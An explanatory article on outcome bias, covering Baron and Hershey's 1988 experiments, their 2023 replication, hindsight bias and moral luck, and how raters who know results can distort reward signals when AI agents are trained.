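# Outcome bias: how knowing the result changes ratings of a decision, and what this does to feedback on AI

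## Judging a decision after its result is known

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher when it turned out well and lower when it turned out badly, even when the result adds no information about how well the decision was made. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to judge medical decisions and gambles. It now also matters for AI, because developers train AI systems on ratings of finished work, and raters can often see how the work turned out.

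Suppose a company uses two AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by issuing commands to a computer one after another. It gives both the same job of changing the layout of a customer table in a live database while other programs are using it. Both agents read the same documentation, see the same warnings and issue the same command at the same point. The command is safe unless another program writes to the table in the same second, in which case it destroys records. Neither agent can check for this. The first agent's command collides with a write and destroys a batch of customer records, while the second agent's command runs without a problem. A rater, either a person or another AI model, then reads the full log of each run and scores it. If the two scores differ, only the collision can explain the difference.

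Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. By that measure the two runs are equal. Both decisions may be poor, since a careful engineer might have copied the table first or waited for a quiet hour, or both may be respectable, if the change was urgent and a collision was very unlikely. A rater can defend either view but has to apply it to both runs. Someone who gives each run two points out of ten is harsh but shows no outcome bias, because the bias is the difference between the two scores.

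Luck is the part of a result that the decision maker could neither foresee nor control. Both agents could foresee that a collision was possible, so the risk was part of the decision, but it was luck that only one of the two runs had a collision.

Since luck stands between a decision and its result, good and bad decisions can each end well or badly:

| Decision | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
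| Good: the agent copies the table, tries the change on the copy, then applies it | The change works | A disk fails during the change and takes the copy with it |
| Bad: the agent applies an untested change and keeps no copy | The change happens to work | The change destroys records |

A rater who judges only by results will give a low rating to a careful agent whose disk failed and a high rating to a careless one whose untested change happened to work. Undeserved praise is easier to overlook. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. They also quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who says that a decision is a bet and should be evaluated on the stakes and the odds.

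### What the decision maker knew and what the judge knows

In the database example, the rater has all the information the agents had. Usually a judge knows less, and then it can be sensible to let the result count. To show when, Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding. Judge information is what only the judge knows when judging, and in the cases that concern Baron and Hershey it includes the result. Joint information is what both have.

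The result of a decision can be a clue to actor information, meaning what the decision maker knew and the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey discuss an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), who asked nurses to judge other nurses' lapses, such as leaving a bed railing down. In one version the patient fell out of bed, and in the other nothing happened. The judges viewed the lapse as more serious after a fall, but this is weak evidence of outcome bias. The nurse at the bedside could see whether the patient was alert or had been sleeping fitfully, and the judges could not. A fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless, and leaving the railing down is a worse decision when the patient is restless. Similarly, someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

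A difference in ratings between good and bad results does not by itself establish a bias, because the result can be a clue to something the decision maker knew and the judge does not. To rule this out, an experimenter has to tell the judge everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, along with the result. Any effect the result still has on the rating is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey designed their 1988 experiments this way. For instance, they told people that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation before telling them how one operation went.

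The same condition applies to the two agents. The record of a run may leave something out, such as a warning that appeared on the first agent's screen but was never logged. In that case, the data loss is some evidence that there was a warning to heed, and a rater who marks the first agent down may be reasoning well. If the record is complete, the rater can't justify the lower mark this way.

### Two routes from the result to the rating

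Baron and Hershey describe two ways a result can affect how people rate a decision. The result can change how probable people think it was, which then affects their rating, or it can affect the rating directly.

Knowing the result can change a rating by changing how probable the result seems. A rater of the first database run might see the lost records, decide that a collision on such a busy table was bound to happen, and conclude that the agent was reckless. The result can also affect the rating directly. A second rater might accept that the odds were tiny, as they would have said beforehand, and still give the run a low score because customers lost their data.

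The distortion on the first route is called hindsight bias, which means judging a result to have been more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. The classic demonstration comes from a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read short accounts of obscure events, including a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account with an added last sentence that reported one of the endings as the true one (for three of the four groups this was false). Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%.

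Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, and made 24 comparisons of an ending's estimated probability with and without the report that it had happened. The report raised the estimate every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts readers considered relevant. Readers who believed the British had won rated the account's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they overestimated what they would have known.

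Fischhoff conceded that there is no correct probability for a single war, and that a reader might reasonably learn something from how it ended. The pattern looks like a bias because people were largely unaware of the shift. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, makes this lack of awareness central to the definition and calls it a form of overconfidence, because people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they still have to learn.

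Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. An online atlas of replications from FORRT, an organisation for reproducible research, lists three for the paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to disregard the outcome, using 890 participants, and found a clear effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.60 (the two group averages lay 0.60 standard deviations apart). The atlas classes two later studies, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), as failures. The study with the largest sample supports the effect, but the two failures are a reason not to rely on the exact size of Fischhoff's original numbers.

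Hindsight bias and outcome bias can be distinguished partly by what one measures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), a study of how people's trust in an automated aid rises and falls, describes hindsight bias as a change in the estimated likelihood of an event and outcome bias as a change in the perceived quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey wanted to isolate the outcome's direct effect on ratings, so they held the probabilities fixed by stating them. Outside the laboratory nobody states them, and the outcome can affect a rating both directly and through the estimated probabilities. The rater of the database run may overestimate the danger and then take off more points for the damage.

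### Moral luck

Philosophers call a related puzzle about blame "moral luck". Bernard Williams introduced the phrase expecting it to sound like a contradiction in terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that the idea conflicts with the principle that people can be morally judged only for what they control. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, gives the example of a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He has little to reproach himself with if nothing comes of it, but he will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over the child. Nagel thought that we find both the principle and the harsher judgement compelling, and he offered no way to reconcile them.

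How much blame someone deserves is a separate question from how well they decided. One may believe that the driver who killed a child deserves more blame than the driver who got home safely, and also that the two decided equally badly about their brakes. Baron and Hershey asked participants about the quality of the thinking because people judging responsibility might properly take the damage into account. In the philosophical debate, some who deny moral luck also appeal to a kind of actor information. They argue that people judge a successful murderer more harshly than an unsuccessful one because success is a fallible sign of how firmly the person intended to kill.

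### How ratings train an AI system

Ratings determine how an AI system changes during training, and the system can't argue with an unfair rating as an employee can with an unfair review. The technique is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high one. Nobody can write a formula for the reward for much of what people want from AI, so developers derive it from human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method in three steps.

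Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements, typically by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements. Finally, the first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

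The reward model gives each piece of work a score r, and the scores have to account for the choices that raters made. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. An item that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. In this standard form, the data include which item the rater picked but not why, so a preference due entirely to luck counts as much as one due entirely to skill.

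In the simplest case the thing under judgement is a single answer to a single prompt, and the rater gives a verdict before anyone has acted on the answer. An agent's work is longer and the world answers back. Its full record is a trajectory: *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, defines it as the sequence of what the agent saw, how it reasoned and what it did, up to the final state of the machine. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

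p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here ρ(s₀) is the chance of starting in situation s₀. Each π term is the chance that the system takes action a when it is in situation s, and each p term after the equals sign is the chance that the world then moves to the next situation. Training can change only the π terms, which are identical in the two database runs up to and including the risky command. The runs diverge at a single p term, the one that covers whether a collision happens.

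### Where the result enters

Anyone who rates a finished trajectory sees the results of the p terms along with those of the π terms. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from vivo AI Lab, describes an agent that learns to operate apps on hundreds of real phones. The lab evaluates whole runs, so both what the phone did and what the agent decided can sway the verdict. On the lab's own benchmark, several language models judge each run and must agree unanimously, and people settle the cases where they differ. Pop-up advertisements, network delays and other anomalies on real phones add a good deal of luck to the results. The lab sends failed runs, and runs that such anomalies spoiled, to a module that looks for the cause and repairs them into usable examples, which should catch some of the bad luck. Runs that the evaluators pass as successful go directly into the examples the agent learns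 to imitate, including any that succeeded by good luck the evaluators didn't notice.

Other developers base the reward almost entirely on the result. In one of the two training methods in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the agent receives a reward only after finishing all its actions, and the reward depends on the final outcome. The other method rewards single steps, but only for tasks where the correct next step is already known. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, takes a middle course. A scoring model checks the completed run against a list of weighted criteria, and the marks add up to one score between 0 and 1. This method can therefore give different scores to two runs that ended alike but differed in the quality of the work, such as two failures where one came much closer to the fault. The database runs pose the opposite problem because the work was the same but the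 endings differed. A list of criteria helps there only if the scorer still gives both runs the same marks after seeing both endings.

Once a run has a score, the training algorithm has to pass it on to the individual actions. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that use computers, uses a common method. The agent attempts the same goal eight times. The algorithm takes each run's reward, subtracts the average of the eight, divides by their standard deviation, and gives the result to every step in the run. The system also scores single steps, but it uses only their average, as part of the run's total. Suppose the two database runs were among the eight, and the rater had marked one down for the lost records. The identical command would receive a lower number in that run than in the other, and so would every harmless step before it.

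## The case against counting the result: the 1988 experiments and their replication

Ward Edwards remarked that a decision is a bet, and a person placing a bet can weigh only what might happen, how likely it is and how much it matters. Baron and Hershey conclude that information arriving after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, because it could not have helped the person deciding and doesn't improve the advice one would give someone else in exactly the same position. They quote Antoine Arnauld, who complained in a 1662 logic textbook that people censure those who acted wisely for misfortunes that came about by chance.

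On this view, a judge needs to know how probable and how desirable each possible result is. In the first case from the 1988 experiments, for example, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive surgery, operating gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, against 10 without it. A judge who cares mainly about length of life and freedom from pain will approve of operating, but one who gives great weight to the risk of dying at once may not. Learning whether the man lived would not change these numbers or help the judge assess how bad pain or early death would be for him.

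Results still have a use on this view. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about the deck and can choose better next time, though they would learn nothing by drawing one from an ordinary deck, putting it back and reshuffling. Baron and Hershey object to counting a result when the judge already has all the facts the decision maker had, and they ran five experiments to test whether people do so anyway.

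### Operations and diagnostic tests

In Experiment 1, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Zero meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. They were told to evaluate "the quality of thinking that went into it". Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs that differed only in the result, and the two cases in each pair were placed as far apart in the questionnaire as possible.

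On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it had turned out well. When a physician decided on the bypass operation, the mean rating was 0.85 if the patient recovered and −0.05 if he died. Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included, which would make the result fair evidence of the decision's quality. That suspicion is less plausible when the patient himself decides. Baron and Hershey still found an effect in such cases, though it was smaller, at 0.48 points compared with 0.80 for physicians.

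The widest gaps came from a choice between two diagnostic tests, and this is also a case with a correct answer. A patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B. Treatment always cures A if the physician identifies it, and cures B a third of the time. One test detects 92% of A cases and 80% of B cases, and the other detects 86% and 98%. The chance of a cure comes out the same:

Test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × ⅓ = 59.3%

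Test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × ⅓ = 59.3%

The physician always chose Test 1, so the right rating was zero. When the test indicated disease A, the students' mean rating was −0.07 if the treatment worked and −1.30 if it failed. The difference was nearly as large when the test indicated disease B.

One pair of cases showed no effect. A physician ordered a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment of a foot infection, and the students rated the decision 1.15 when the patient recovered and 1.20 when he did not. Perhaps they saw no connection between a useless test and the patient's recovery, though they were wrong to approve of ordering it.

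The averages also don't show how often students gave both versions of a case the same rating. Across 140 comparisons, they rated the successful version higher in 44.3%, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. This is a known drawback of a within-subjects design, in which each participant judges both versions of a case. People notice the match and try to be consistent, so the experiment probably understates how much the result would affect someone who saw only one version.

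### Three explanations, and a test of one of them

Baron and Hershey suggest three reasons why results might sway people. One is that people may overgeneralise a useful rule. Judging decisions by results often works, because judges seldom know everything the decision maker knew. But people may learn the rule too rigidly, perhaps from seeing others punished for reasonable decisions that ended badly, and keep applying it where it doesn't help.

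Another is salience, meaning that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A judge who learns that a patient died during surgery thinks of the risk of death as a reason not to operate. That reason stays prominent even if the judge tries to consider the case as it stood beforehand.

They also suggest that people may treat luck as a personal trait, as if some had a knack for choosing whatever will turn out well. They connect this with psychologist Ellen Langer's (1975) finding that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves.

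Experiment 2 tested whether salience explains outcome bias. Forty-one students rated decisions on a wider scale, from −30 to 30, and then scored the importance of arguments for and against them, such as the argument that surgery might kill a patient who would otherwise live ten more years. For each decision, Baron and Hershey added up the scores of the arguments in favour and subtracted the scores of those against. If salience explains the bias, this total should be higher after a good result than after a bad one.

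The balance shifted reliably only for operations that a physician had chosen, not for operations that a patient had chosen or for decisions about an X-ray. Yet the result changed the ratings of the decisions themselves in every group, by 4.97 points for physicians' operations, 4.15 for patients' operations and 3.50 for the X-ray. Baron and Hershey say they cannot explain the discrepancy. Salience may contribute in some cases, but it can't be the whole explanation.

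The X-ray cases also show that outcome bias is separate from ordinary misjudgement. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed not to treat it at once unless the probability reaches 20%. The X-ray detects 80% of cancers but also raises a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive X-ray would therefore lift the probability only to

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17.4%.

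Since that is below 20%, the X-ray could not justify treatment, and the physician should have skipped it. The students instead rated ordering it above skipping it, by 16.8 to −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and by 11.2 to −9.3 when she had cancer. They were wrong about the X-ray in both cases, and they also let the outcome affect their ratings.

### Gambles

A medical decision is never as simple as these descriptions, and participants may have doubted that they had all the facts. For Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey switched to gambles and told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event. In one story, a man visiting some holiday property can choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. He will learn how the gamble would have come out even if he takes the $200. The students used the same scale from −30 to 30, and Baron and Hershey report these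 mean ratings:

| The choice | Took the riskier option and won | Took the riskier option and lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, or an 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 25% chance of $200, or a 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| $100, or a 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
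| $20, or a 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

The 80% chance of $300 is worth $240 on average, so taking it is defensible, as is a cautious person's choice of the certain $200. In the bottom two rows, the options have equal average values. Whichever option a student preferred, the spin of the wheel gave no reason to change the rating. Yet on average, the students rated a winner's choice 9.9 points higher than a loser's. In three of the four rows, the rating was on the "correct" side of zero for the winner's choice and on the "incorrect" side for the loser's.

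The less expected finding is in the two right-hand columns, where the man took the safer option and received the same amount of money in both versions. (In the second row the safer option was itself a gamble, and he won it both times.) The versions differed only in what he would have received from the riskier option. The students still rated his choice about 5 points higher when the riskier option would have lost. They can't have been reacting to a loss here, because he lost nothing, though that might explain the difference in the left-hand columns.

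Baron and Hershey borrowed this comparison from regret theory, an account of choice in which people compare what they get with what they would have got by choosing differently. Judges who know how both options came out may make the same comparison on someone else's behalf. The results again partly supported the salience explanation. The students gave more importance to arguments that fitted the gamble's result when the man had taken the gamble, but not reliably when he had turned it down.

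### Predicting competence and trusting a partner

In everyday English, a "bad decision" can mean one that ended badly. Participants who use the phrase this way would be answering a different question from the one the experimenters meant, so their lower ratings after a failure would not be misjudgments. In Experiment 4, the experimenters therefore also had 29 students predict the physician's future competence as a decision maker, on a scale from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). The students imagined that patients would use these predictions to choose their doctors.

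The instructions ruled out several legitimate reasons for counting the result. The physician did not perform the procedure, had no control over which member of the hospital's staff did, and knew nothing relevant that the students did not know. The patient could not decide and asked for the physician's advice. Baron and Hershey also used ratings only from students who said at the end that the result should not count towards their ratings.

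The students predicted competence 3.4 points higher after good results than after bad ones, and rated the decisions 2.9 points higher. The two effects correlated at 0.85 across participants, so students who let the result sway one judgement tended to let it sway the other. Both effects are small, and in 62% of the pairs a student predicted exactly the same competence after success and failure. But a request for a prediction is harder to misread than a request for an evaluation. A company choosing which of the two database agents to use for its next job would be making this kind of prediction.

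Experiment 5 tested trust and gave participants a good reason to rate a decision maker who lost higher. The 111 participants were students in a course on thinking and decision making that Baron taught. Each saw only one version of the story (a between-subjects design). They imagined that another student would choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the proportions in the other, the "mystery" deck. The student chose one deck for the first draw and the other for the second.

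Suppose the student begins with the mystery deck, and every proportion of red cards is equally likely. A red card suggests that the deck has many red cards, so the chance of drawing red from it next time rises to two thirds. After a black card, the chance falls to one third. The chance for the ordinary deck stays at one half. A student who won on the mystery deck should therefore have stayed with it, while a student who lost was right to switch.

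Before and after reading the story, participants stated whether they would let this student make two more choices for them, at prices from being paid $5 to paying $5. Their willingness changed as follows:

| What happened | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won both times | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost both times | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won both times | 5 | 0 | 22 |
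| Ordinary deck first, lost both times | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Most participants (67 of 111) did not change their minds, and many wrote that everything was luck. Those who did mostly shifted in the winner's favour, even in the top two rows, where the loser had decided better. Only one of the people who showed the bias gave the result as a reason, writing that the student "still beat the odds". Many participants criticised the student for picking a deck nobody knew anything about, and this was especially common among those who had read about a loss. The criticism applies equally to the winner, so the pattern fits the salience explanation.

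All five experiments concerned decisions by other people. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, asked 159 people in Spain to judge an imaginary decision of their own. They chose between a broker with a 43% chance of success and one with a 54% chance, and about 20 minutes later learned that they had gained or lost €750. Native Spanish speakers who took part in Spanish rated their choice at 6.28 out of 7 after a gain and 4.93 after a loss. Those who took part in English, a foreign language, rated theirs at 6.36 and 3.92.

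### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely, and most of the 1988 experiments let participants see both versions of each case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of Experiment 1 with 692 people recruited online. They registered their main predictions and analyses in advance. Each participant read one version of the bypass story, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed, and rated the decision on the original scale from −3 to 3.

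The mean rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Cohen's d was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Both effects are large by the usual standards of psychology. The average participant still called the decision correct after the operation failed, but was less sure. Participants also disagreed more about failures than about successes, with standard deviations of 1.47 and 0.81. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat Baron and Hershey, and classifies it as successful.

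The figure for patients is probably the better measure of outcome bias. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings, 48 raised ethical concerns, mostly that the patient should have made the choice. Of those 48, 45 had read a version in which the physician decided, and the concern was more common after a failure (29 people) than after a success (16). Baron and Hershey had avoided this objection in Experiment 4 by stating that the patient had asked for advice. The replication didn't state this, so a failed operation could remind people that the physician should have let the patient choose. Being reminded of this only by a failure is itself a form of outcome bias, but the experiment was about the odds, not consent.

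Participants had to answer four questions correctly before giving a rating, and this may have enlarged the effect. One question was whether the operation had succeeded, which drew their attention to the result just before they judged the decision and may have made them think the researchers wanted them to use it. When the journal's editor raised this problem, the researchers said in their published answer, *Reply to 2nd R&R decision letter review*, that removing such questions or varying their order had made no difference in other replications. They did not test whether the questions affected ratings of this story, and they list this among the study's limitations.

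The replication also gave some hints about what causes the effect. When the operation had succeeded, participants were more likely to think that most people would have gone ahead with it. In an unplanned analysis by Aiyer and colleagues, this belief accounted for about 15% of the effect. This is weak evidence, because participants stated the belief after rating the decision and may have adjusted it to match. Views about responsibility explained none of the effect. Participants held the decision maker more responsible for successes than for failures (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale), so the lower ratings after a failure don't seem to come from holding the decision maker more responsible.

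### What participants say should count

Baron and Hershey argue that people who count the result violate their own standards as well as those of decision analysts. In Experiment 1, they asked the last eight students whether the result should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the effect. Four of the eight said they had not considered the result, yet all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. In Experiment 4, 29 of 33 students said the result should not count when judging the quality of a decision, and the effect reported above comes from those 29. Many of them conceded afterwards that the result had probably influenced them, and said they hadn't thought about the matter before.

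The few who thought results should count gave various reasons, some of them in a pilot study. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", which expresses the belief that luck is a trait. Others thought the result indicates how well someone decided, which is the overgeneralised rule. Some asserted that nothing matters more than the result when a life is at stake. The comments show that some people hold the beliefs that two of the explanations require, but not how much those beliefs contribute to the effect in everyone else.

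The replication found the opposite. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether one should take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people, about 6%, answered 1 or 2, and the four group averages ranged from 4.13 to 4.49. When explaining their ratings, 116 participants cited the outcome.

Several differences between the studies could account for this. The 1988 students had just rated pairs of cases that were identical except for the result, so the question drew their attention to a possible inconsistency. In Experiment 4 they also had to justify their answers in writing. The online participants had seen one story with one ending, and had nothing to compare it with. They were also older, with an average age of 39, and were not all students at one university. The data cannot show which of these differences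 mattered.

The 44 people who rejected the use of results still showed the effect. Those who read about a success gave a mean rating of 1.71, and those who read about a failure gave 0.96 (Cohen's d = 0.64). With so few people, the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Participants also answered the question about whether results should count after learning how the operation went, and those who had read about a success were somewhat more inclined to think that results matter, so the 44 are not a clean random split between the two endings. Still, their ratings agree with those of the 1988 students who took the same position.

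The charge of self-contradiction fails for the other 94%, because a person who thinks that results should count, and who counts them, is consistent. To show that this person's rule is wrong, critics need the argument about bets, which is that everyone in the study knew the odds and the death of one patient did not change them. The experiments show that people count the result even when they know the odds, but whether that is a mistake depends on the argument about bets.

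### Do successes raise ratings or do failures lower them?

Neither Experiment 1 nor the replication included a group that rated the decision without learning the result. Aiyer and colleagues point out that they therefore cannot say how much a good or bad result moved the ratings. The gap between 1.78 and 0.68 could come from good results raising the ratings, bad results lowering them, or both, and anyone who wants to correct a biased rating needs to know which.

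Experiment 5 offers a partial answer, because its participants stated their willingness to trust the other student before reading the story. In the two winning groups combined, 18 people became more willing to trust the student and one became less willing. In the losing groups, 5 became more willing and 20 less. Wins and losses thus moved trust by similar amounts in opposite directions. The baseline is not ideal, since participants gave it before they knew either which decks the student had chosen or the results.

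In *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Lipshitz and Barak (1995) had officers of the Israel Defense Forces evaluate military decisions in six versions of two cases. They found that bad results affected the evaluations more than good ones did. This need not conflict with the card-game finding, because card games and military operations differ in many ways.

### Why the effect sizes do not compare

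The effect sizes are much larger in the replication than in the original, but the two studies used different designs, so Cohen's d does not mean the same thing in both. For the same bypass story, Aiyer and colleagues calculate a d of 0.53 for physicians and 0.21 for patients from the 1988 data, against 1.10 and 0.77 from their own. For that story alone, the 1988 figure for patients is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

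In a between-subjects design, one divides the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. In a within-subjects design each person supplies two ratings, and a common method divides the average difference by the standard deviation of those differences. If both sets of ratings have the same standard deviation s, and the correlation between a person's two ratings is r, then

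standard deviation of the differences = s × √(2(1 − r)).

When people who rate one version highly also rate the other highly, r is close to 1 and the differences vary little. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the differences then gives a much larger d than dividing by s. At r = 0.9, for example, d is more than twice as large. There are other ways to calculate d for paired ratings, and researchers often don't say which one they used.

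Experiment 1 shows that comparing values of d calculated in different ways can be misleading. Over all seven pairs, the students' ratings differed by 0.70 points, and d calculated from the differences is 0.90. For the physician's bypass decision alone, the ratings differed by more, 0.90 points, but d calculated from the means and standard deviations of the ratings is only 0.53. Averaging over many cases also reduces random variation and so raises d. This may partly explain why *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a d as high as 1.69, from 46 people whose ratings the researchers averaged over four dilemmas. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, which also compares each person's ratings with one another, d is 0.73 for 409 people.

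Comparing raw points avoids the problem of units, but not the effect of memory. The 1988 students, unlike the online participants, could recall their first rating and repeat it. The editor wanted the researchers to state that they had replicated the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Reply to 2nd R&R decision letter review*, they answered that effect sizes should not be compared across the two designs, and limited their claim to the existence and direction of the effect. They did adopt the editor's suggestion that using a single story could have contributed to the larger figure.

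A study by Vives and colleagues is a fairer comparison for the replication because it used the same story and design. They gave 684 students in Barcelona the bypass story with the physician deciding, and each student saw one ending. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the decision 0.42 points higher after a success if they read the story in Spanish and 0.54 points higher if they read it in English, a Cohen's d of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. In the replication, participants rated the physician's decision 1.36 points higher after a success on a scale of the same length, which is more than twice the effect. The two studies differed in their participants, the wording of the scale and whether people had to confirm the result before rating.

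## The case for counting the result: evidence, incentives and learning

The argument about bets assumes that the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. Outside the laboratory, judges seldom do, and Baron and Hershey never claimed that such judges should ignore results. Four years after their experiments, Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by results is justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on judging by results for failing to establish that it is a bias. A result can be evidence of how carefully someone decided. Rewarding or punishing results may also motivate people whose effort nobody can observe, or teach them to act differently next time.

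### Results as evidence of care

Suppose a company has 200 AI agents do one job each. Half of the agents are careful and test each change before applying it, and they succeed 90% of the time. The others skip the test and succeed 70% of the time. On average, the jobs end like this:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Careless agents | 70 | 30 | 100 |
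| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

A rater who knows these rates, but sees only how one job ended, can work out how likely it is that a careful agent did it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(careful | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%

P(careful | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 25%.

Before seeing the result, the rater should have put the probability that the agent was careless at 50%. A failure changes that probability much more than a success does, because failures are rarer and careless agents produce three quarters of them. Lipshitz and Barak found that bad results affected Israeli officers' evaluations more than good ones did. The officers may have been reasoning well if they believed that competent commanders seldom fail.

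The same numbers limit how far a rating should move. If the rater thinks careful work deserves 8 points out of ten and careless work 4, the probability-weighted average is 6.25 after a success and 5 after a failure. The outcome therefore justifies a gap of 1.25 points, but not one of 3. The justified gap depends on how much care improves the odds of success. If careless agents succeeded 88% of the time, a failure would lower the probability that an agent is careful only from 50% to 45%.

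If the rater can see from the log whether the agent ran the test, the result adds no useful information. A careful agent that failed should get 8 points, and a careless one that succeeded should get 4. If the log is only partial, the result should still count for something. Suppose the log makes the rater 90% sure that the agent was careful. A failure then lowers this to 75% and a success raises it to 92%, so the justified gap between the ratings after a success and after a failure shrinks from 1.25 points to about 0.7.

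Baron and Hershey accept this kind of reasoning and also grant that the severity of the harm can be a clue to how negligent someone was.

Lipshitz answers that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent", the fallacy of inferring A from "if A, then B" and "B". The probabilistic version would presumably be that bad decisions tend to end badly and this one ended badly, so it was probably a bad decision. That is a fallacy, because if 95% of the company's agents were careful, there would still be an 86% chance that an agent that failed was careful. But the case for counting results depends only on the weaker claim that a failure makes carelessness more likely, and it does here, raising the probability from 5% to 14%. Lipshitz also argues, correctly, that researchers can study judgement by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias, but a rater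 still has to know how much weight to give the result.

Experiments can test whether people give the outcome too much weight. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, studied how people judge auditors, the accountants who check a company's books. People think an auditor more likely to have been negligent once they learn that an audit turned out badly, and Peecher and Piercey point out that they generally should. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each person's opinion should have changed, given that person's prior beliefs.

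People overreacted to the result when the correct probability of negligence was relatively low and underreacted when it was relatively high. Peecher and Piercey call the underreaction "reverse outcome bias". They had predicted both errors from prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In the example of the 200 agents, the correct probability of carelessness after a failure is 75%. If that is high enough to make people underreact, a rater who sees only the failure may be too lenient, and a procedure that reduces the influence of results would make the rating worse.

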